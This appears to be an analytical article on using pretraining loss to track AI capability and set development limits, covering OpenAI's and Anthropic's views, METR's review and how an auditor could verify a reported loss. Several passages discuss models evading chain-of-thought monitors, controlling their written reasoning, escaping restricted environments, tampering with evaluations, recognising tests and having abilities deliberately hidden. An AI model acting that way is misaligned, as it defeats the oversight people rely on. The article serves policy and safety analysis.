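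Pachocki's strongest example is mathematics. For more than a year, OpenAI had evaluated its models partly by giving them open problems. When it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, it began getting one groundbreaking result after another. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them today.

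He also grants that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, made the same point more bluntly in response to the chart. The thresholds describe what happened. The prediction for 0.68 to 0.70 is hard to refute because almost any impressive new ability would seem to confirm it. OpenAI could make it testable by publishing a list of problems that no current model can solve and saying which ones it expects a model at 0.70 to solve.

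Mowshowitz raises the more basic objection that loss and mathematical ability both improved, but so did nearly everything else at these companies, including reinforcement learning, data, software and computing power. Two quantities that both improve every year will be strongly correlated even if neither affects the other.

For the ten Claude models with both a loss value and an AECI score, date predicts AECI about as well as loss does. The correlation with AECI is 0.99 for date and −0.98 for loss, so the strong correlation for loss doesn't by itself show that loss adds anything to date as a predictor.

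A fairer test compares models from the same month. In August, September and November 2026, Anthropic had one newly released model and one unreleased model with a lower loss.

| Month | Released model | Loss of the unreleased model, relative to it | AECI of the unreleased model, relative to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Fable 5.1 | −0.010 | +1.2 |
| September | Opus 5.5 | −0.012 | +4.4 |
| November | Fable 5.2 | −0.012 | +6.9 |

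The model with the lower loss scored higher in all three months, by an average of about 4 points. This is better evidence for Pachocki's claim than the overall correlation, because release date can't explain the difference. It could still reflect newer post-training, since companies usually finish work on a model some time before releasing it.

The reverse comparison is between models with almost the same loss but different dates. The unreleased August model had a loss of 0.238 and scored 175.8. Fable 5.2 came out in November with a loss of 0.237 and scored 179.4. Three months of other improvements therefore added 3.6 points, nearly as much as the average gap in the same-month comparisons. Loss seems to help predict capability even when the date is known, but there are too few models here to tell how much of the gain lower loss caused.

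Loss tracks capability less closely among OpenAI's older models. Across GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3, the correlation between loss and AECI is 0.08, so loss did not help rank them. But four models is a very small sample, and their training differed in a way that loss can't measure.

The mathematics results have the same weakness. The move to the 0.76 model probably changed the post-training as well as the base model. OpenAI could separate their effects by applying the same post-training to several base models with different losses and testing each on the same open problems. A model from another company would also help if it reached 0.76 on OpenAI's code after a different kind of training. Microsoft's model, at 0.819, hasn't reached that level.

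### Faster capability growth in 2024

Another way to compare loss and capability is to check when each began improving faster. If lower loss were the main source of new capability, both should have sped up at about the same time.

Epoch AI looked for a speedup in four measures of capability: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results and checked how well each predicted the later ones, mainly over the next six months. On the first three measures, two straight lines described the results best, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others.

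These models began to appear in 2024, during the long flat stretch in OpenAI's loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. On most of Epoch's measures, the field was advancing faster than before, but someone who saw only the loss curve would have concluded that OpenAI's progress had nearly stopped.

Epoch's result may not apply to every kind of ability. The three measures that showed a speedup rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. The WeirdML index, which tests models with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speedup. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, which makes a change in pace harder to detect. The flat loss may have reflected some abilities more accurately than others, but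 Epoch's data are too limited to settle this.

### The steep fall in loss in 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models. The first line falls by 0.022 a year, and the second, which starts in February 2026, falls by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

The sevenfold figure is less certain than the change itself because it comes from dividing by a very small number. If the earlier pace had been 0.035 a year, the same fall in 2026 would be 4.5 times as fast. 机器之心 gives the range in METR's analysis as roughly 4 to 10 times.

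The flat stretch is also partly due to OpenAI's choice of which models to build products on. GPT-4.5 already had a loss of 0.876 in February 2025, but OpenAI then returned to base models with higher losses. Counting only the models that set a new low gives a smoother history, in which the loss fell by about 0.018 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and by about 0.066 a year from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. Progress still sped up by this measure, but less than fourfold.

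The test text or the tokenizer, discussed earlier, could explain part of the change. Pachocki gives automation only a small share of the credit, though he says AI systems have already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

According to 机器之心, METR's analysis found no comparable acceleration in capability as measured by ECI. Kaplan's scores for OpenAI's models are consistent with that finding.

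| Period | Change in loss | Change in AECI | AECI points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o3 (11 months) | −0.002 | +22 | 24 |
| o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra (19 months) | −0.141 | +27.4 | 17 |

AECI rose faster in the period when the loss hardly changed. The second period includes most of 2025, before the loss began to fall steeply, so AECI may have risen faster in 2026 than the 17-point average suggests. Even so, these figures show nothing close to a sevenfold speedup.

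One possible reason is that the largest one-time gains from reasoning training came in 2024 and early 2025, and better pretraining has since replaced them as the main source of progress. Capability could then rise steadily even though the source of the gains had changed. Another possible reason is that the index covers only the abilities its benchmarks test. If solving open problems in mathematics is as large an advance as Pachocki believes, much of it might not appear in AECI. This is the best argument for tracking loss alongside benchmarks, but it can't be checked with the published scores.

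If OpenAI's loss kept falling at 0.156 a year from the unreleased model's 0.732, it would reach 0.70 after about two and a half months and 0.68 after four. Pachocki's next window would then open in early 2027. It could easily take longer, because the fitted line covers less than a year of releases and the loss should fall more slowly as it approaches the floor.

### Anthropic's released and unreleased models

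机器之心 describes Anthropic's loss curve as much steeper in 2026, but the values it lists support this only if the unreleased models are included. The loss fell by about 0.027 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and slightly more slowly, by about 0.022 a year, from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2. From Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model, it fell by about 0.043 a year.

AECI follows a similar pattern. The scores of released models rose by about 22 points a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5, and by about 23 a year from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2. The three unreleased models gained 10.5 points between August and November, a rate of 42 a year. That rate is very uncertain because it covers only three months. If the true difference between the first and last model were 4 points smaller or larger, the rate would be 26 or 58 a year.

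The comparison with OpenAI therefore only partly supports using loss as a common measure. Both curves fell in 2026, but Anthropic's released models show no sharp break like the one in OpenAI's. The press figures also have a gap of more than a year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview, so they would not show a change of pace within that period.

### Training runs below 10^26 operations

Anthropic gave a limit of 10^26 operations per training run for most of its 2026 Claude models. Some of the models under that limit advanced the frontier, and many used far fewer operations. Sam McCandlish said that people tend to overestimate how much compute the company's models need.

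A model that uses 500 billion parameters for each token and trains on 33 trillion tokens would need just under 10^26 operations, at an estimated six operations per parameter per token. The limit therefore still allows very large runs. The largest of the 2026 models may have exceeded it, since Anthropic's statement doesn't cover all of them.

According to 机器之心, Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms have contributed so much in recent years that total training compute is now a far worse indicator of a model's capability than pretraining loss. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in any training run, even if it did not limit the speed of its own research.

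Kaplan of Anthropic considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies use it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If a company uses a large model to write training text for a smaller one, the smaller model's training run may appear to need little compute because the total leaves out the compute used to produce the text.

### METR's review of Anthropic

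METR had a chance to look behind the curves. Its staff carried out a review at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to estimate how much AI systems were speeding up the company's own research. A German translation, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, lists what Anthropic let them see:

- measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning
- the amount of training compute in each area
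- benchmark results for internal models
- forecasts of how future models would measure up
- the company's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work
- interviews with staff

This is much more than the two curves that Kaplan published. A reviewer who can compare pretraining, reinforcement learning and compute side by side can begin to work out why a capability score rose, which isn't possible from the public figures.

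Much of that evidence remains secret because Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. It removed much of what METR considered most informative. METR kept control of its overall conclusions about risk and could say whether they depended on redacted material. It also published a table describing the important evidence, as far as Anthropic allowed. METR acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

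Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Publishing everything would have let others debate the conclusions, but probably not settle them.

thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the speedup. It saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that judgement.

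The estimate depends partly on models that the public can't use. According to thezvi, an earlier Anthropic system card put the speedup at about 1.7 times, and adding the recent internal models raised it to about 1.9. Someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was one jump at Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace. They could make much the same argument from the released Claude models in Kaplan's figures.

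METR's estimate was also higher than some informed observers had expected. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, while Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 had put it at 1.5 times or more.

Finding the cause of a speedup is harder than measuring it. In April, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview's gains exceeded the earlier trend but came from factors other than AI-assisted research. It therefore concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated research, which it describes as compressing two years of progress into one. It was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

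METR's central estimate matches that pace, but this alone doesn't show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. If capabilities advance at twice the old rate and AI accounts for 60% of the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.6 times the old one. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless thinks, based on the review and Anthropic's policy, that the company has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Loss curves can't resolve the disagreement, because loss would fall the same way whether people or AI systems found the improvements.

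## Using loss to set limits on development

Long before OpenAI proposed a limit, Anthropic tied its safety testing to effective compute, which it could estimate from cross-entropy loss. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more computation. In 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when its models need stronger safeguards. The first version required new tests for dangerous abilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even partway through a training run.

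With the exponent of 0.154 used earlier, a fourfold rise removes 19% of the loss above the floor. If the previous model had a loss of 0.90, the next would have triggered new tests at about 0.82 with a floor of 0.50, or at about 0.85 with a floor of 0.65. Uncertainty about the floor did little harm, because a bad estimate only made the company test too early or too late. Anthropic compared each model only with its own earlier ones, so it didn't need a test text that suited other laboratories. A 2024 revision of the policy called for a fresh assessment after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods, which can make a model more capable without lowering its pretraining loss.

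Anthropic has since moved towards measuring finished models. It began using its capability index in evaluations under the policy with Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The policy's current threshold for automated research concerns "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which a loss figure can't establish on its own.

### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki proposes using loss to limit development as well as to schedule tests. Developers would agree on a limit and promise not to cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Further limits would follow, based on "perplexity and other measurements", so loss would not have to be the only criterion.

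Pachocki's main reason is that he thinks surprising new abilities come mostly from better pretraining, and loss measures improvements in pretraining whether people or AI systems made them. He worries most about AI systems that discover better pretraining algorithms. In mathematics, OpenAI's models went abruptly from attempting open problems to solving them. He notes that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does, but that its researchers have often missed simple ideas for years. He therefore considers a similarly sudden series of pretraining advances conceivable as soon as 2027. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but probably not fast enough to keep up with those advances.

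The comparison with mathematics is imperfect because a mathematician or a proof checker can verify a proof directly, whereas a laboratory has to test a new pretraining method in runs of several sizes. Limited computing power for experiments could slow the avalanche even if the ideas came quickly. But Pachocki claims only that the avalanche is conceivable, and developers would need to agree on a limit before they knew whether it would happen.

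He did not set a first threshold. Davidmanheim reports in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that three OpenAI employees, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, quickly told critics that the company wasn't making a specific proposal. OpenAI already has a model with a loss of 0.732, and Pachocki expects new transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. Any limit that OpenAI has not yet crossed must be below 0.732, so it could stop the company at most about 0.03 above that range.

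The milestone for resuming development is equally unsettled. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming would be safe, and that nobody is likely to find a way soon. Without an agreed test, companies could lift the limit out of impatience.

### Advantages over compute limits and benchmarks

Existing rules mostly use training compute to decide which models need special attention. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than that. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has called since June for a lower threshold of 10^25. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that efficiency has historically improved 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, better methods would cancel out the tenfold reduction in a little over two years.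 A loss limit would not need this kind of revision, because a more efficient method reaches the limit with less compute.

A limit on pretraining loss would, however, keep another assumption behind the compute rules. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that planned laws in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China largely assumed that larger pretraining runs were the path to more advanced AI. Companies were already turning to reasoning methods. Caputo also saw growing evidence that progress from pretraining might be stalling. OpenAI's steep fall in loss during 2026 contradicts this for at least one company. But companies did shift to reasoning methods, and a limit on pretraining loss alone would not cover them.

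Loss also saturates less easily than benchmark scores, and a company can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. The company can forecast loss from small runs and cancel a large run that it expects to cross the limit. The finished model's capability is much harder to predict, and employees may already be using the model by the time evaluators have measured its capability.

Some people outside OpenAI support using loss because of these advantages. In a statement quoted by thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR called it "a natural metric to track and create limits around" in many possible schemes for slowing development. Another METR employee, who posts as Tenobrus and was speaking personally, was unsure that loss was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI reported his company's result on OpenAI's test set and promised to share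 its pretraining progress on a common test set. His statement endorsed OpenAI's transparency and better coordination, but it did not commit Microsoft to a limit.

### Gains from reinforcement learning

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool and wants to work with other laboratories on shared measures, but he objects to basing limits on loss. He objects partly because loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning. A limit anywhere between 0.876 and 0.902 on OpenAI's test text would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 was more capable, with an AECI score of 149 against 137.

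Pachocki had already conceded that loss does not account for advances outside pretraining. His proposal could still be defended on the grounds that limiting the base model also limits what later training can achieve. The ScaleRL experiments support this to some extent, since the larger model reached a higher ceiling. But the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3, at almost the same loss, shows that capability can rise a long way before such a ceiling matters.

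Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) raise the most serious version of this concern in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They work with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and think today's base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Such a system could then most likely build even more capable ones without any company crossing the loss limit. They still favour the limit because they think this objection shows it is incomplete, not harmful.

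Pachocki's "other measurements" could catch some of the models that a loss limit misses. For example, if developers had combined the 0.89 loss limit with an AECI limit of 145, the rule would have caught GPT-4.5 on loss and o3 on capability. It would still have allowed o1, which had a loss of 0.904 and an AECI score of 142.5.

### Incentives to report a higher loss

A research team normally wants the lowest loss it can get, but under a limit on loss, a company would benefit from reporting a higher one, as long as its products didn't suffer. Kaplan cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for influencing it. He argues that a company wouldn't have to cheat, because ordinary choices about how to train and test a base model can raise the reported loss without making the finished model noticeably weaker.

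Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so a worse figure costs a company almost nothing. But Kaplan argues that a company that wanted to lower its capability scores would have to make its product worse or misreport the results, and that auditors could more easily catch the misreporting.

This objection is sound, although Kaplan doesn't show how large the effect would be. Larsen and colleagues think outsiders would probably notice the most blatant manipulation, and that developers could improve the rule over time. They also consider a loss limit harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it depends on a concrete number. But even an honest auditor could struggle to decide whether a new training objective or an unusual tokenizer broke the rule, since such changes might have a good research purpose.

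A limit would at least give companies a reason to keep test text out of their training data, since a leak would bring them closer to the limit.

### More reinforcement learning on smaller base models

Kaplan also expects a cap on pretraining to change where companies put their effort. They could apply far more reinforcement learning to a smaller, cheaper base model, or move some ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage. This is economically plausible. The ScaleRL results suggest that a company restricted to a weaker base model would need much more reinforcement learning to get the same result, but it would also have more compute to spare. After a year of 2.8-fold efficiency gains, it could reach the same loss limit with about 36% of the original pretraining compute.

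Kaplan considers that route riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, sets of tasks with rules for awarding rewards. Heavy training magnifies the effect of any mistake in those rules. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some of its recent incidents.

He supports the argument with misalignment scores from automated tests of four models that entered post-training at about the same time. Lower scores are better.

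| Model, from smallest to largest base model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The scores improve steadily as the base model grows, but Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. The comparison covers only four models, all from one company. Fable 5.2 also showed the greatest awareness that it was being tested, which may partly explain its better behavior. Nor does the comparison directly test the effect of a cap, because it doesn't show what happens when a company compensates for a small base model with extra reinforcement learning. An experiment that matched models on capability and varied the balance between base model training and reinforcement learning would be much more informative.

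OpenAI, by contrast, worries mainly that lower loss makes models harder to monitor. It found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves chain-of-thought monitors less to read. It also reported some decline in the legibility of GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning. Kaplan acknowledges the problem and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 can control what it writes in its chain of thought better than earlier Claude models could. He replies that the models used as monitors can also improve with pretraining, and that they can check for specific misconduct, such as escaping a restricted environment or tampering with an evaluation. That should help when misconduct appears in a model's actions, but less so when a harmful plan leaves no trace in its actions or written reasoning.

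Kaplan concludes that capping pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted is the greater risk. His evidence makes this a reasonable concern but doesn't prove it. The concern is much weaker if the rule also limits reinforcement learning.

### Unused efficiency gains

Larsen and colleagues warn that, even with perfect measurements, researchers could keep discovering better pretraining methods while the limit prevented them from using those methods to reach a lower loss. They call these unused improvements an overhang, which could leak to a competitor or allow very fast progress once the limit ended.

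Suppose a company stays at a loss of 0.73 for a year while its methods become 2.8 times as efficient. With a floor of 0.50 and an exponent of 0.154, its first unrestricted run could reach about 0.70 with the same compute. The company would enter the range that concerns Pachocki in one step, with no intermediate models to study.

Larsen and colleagues reply that an overhang does more harm than good only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained, and that developers could lift the limit gradually. Larsen and colleagues would also prefer to restrict research on pretraining algorithms, so that fewer unused improvements build up. Stein-Perlman considers limits on creating capable models the wrong approach and would rather cap compute or delay the deployment of new models. Larsen and colleagues say those alternatives have overhangs too, because a company can quickly return compute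 to capability research, and a delayed model is ready to use as soon as the delay ends.

### Kaplan's alternatives

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with several other measures. An index such as ECI would track the capability of finished models, so it would include gains from reinforcement learning, at least for the abilities its benchmarks test.

He also proposes testing directly whether a model can evade monitoring. This ability is closer to the danger Pachocki wants to contain than loss or general capability is, and testing for it could provide the concrete milestone his proposal lacks. But a model that recognises the test may behave differently, and Pachocki expects such awareness to increase as loss falls.

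Another measure would track how much AI speeds up AI research and how much of the work still involves people. It addresses uncontrolled self-improvement most directly, but it is hard to turn into a precise limit. If developers had agreed to stop at twice the old pace, METR's estimate of 1.3 to 3 times for Anthropic could not have shown whether the company had reached that limit.

Kaplan would let embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, test powerful models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to having such evaluators. Kaplan also supports a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for a waiting period between the completion of a new frontier model and its use in AI capability research.

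A waiting period can be enforced without agreement on a capability score. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and put the effort into security and alignment research. An outside evaluator could check such a delay from the company's computing records. But six weeks might be far too short to solve the problem that prompted the delay, whereas Pachocki's limit would remain until developers had met the milestone.

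### Verifying a reported loss

An auditor needs to measure every model's loss in the same unit before comparing it with a shared limit. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer divides text into many more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token of Anthropic's models. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, but one uses 25% more tokens. If the model with fewer tokens has a loss of 0.80 per token, the other has a loss of 0.64, and a limit of 0.70 would stop only the model with more tokens. OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to adjust for, and measuring loss in bits per byte would correct it. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test set.

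Alternatively, each company could promise not to go below its own current loss, measured on its own text. That would avoid comparing laboratories, but it would preserve the leader's advantage, so companies that were behind might refuse.

A trustworthy measurement would require much more than a number supplied by the company. The auditor would need:

- the base model's weights, with training records and earlier snapshots that connect them to the finished model
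- test text that the company has not seen, and independent software to calculate the loss
- the training code and data, to judge whether unusual choices had a genuine research purpose
- records of later training, including any next-token prediction during reinforcement learning
- enough compute to train a copy of the base model a little further

Larsen and colleagues suggest this further training as a way to uncover abilities that a company has deliberately hidden. The auditor could give several of the company's models the same short course of training. If the loss fell by about 0.005 for the older models and by 0.04 for the new one, the company's original figure probably understated how good the new model was. This would not catch everything. Larsen and colleagues warn that some training data might worsen the loss in ways that are hard to reverse.

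The rule also has to specify when in training the loss counts, because loss falls quickly at the end of a run. It also has to cover results close to the limit. If the limit is 0.700 and the auditor measures 0.702 with a standard error of 0.002, the true value could easily be on either side. Developers could require a clear margin above the limit or a second measurement on more text, and they would have to choose who makes the final decision. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki doesn't name an adjudicator in his post, and they support the proposal provided a reasonable third party fills the role.

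The adjudicator could publish the final loss without revealing much, as OpenAI and Anthropic have already done with theirs. The evidence behind it is more sensitive, because an auditor who inspected training code and data to verify a loss would see the kind of information that Anthropic redacted from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Other laboratories would therefore probably have to accept the result without seeing most of the evidence.
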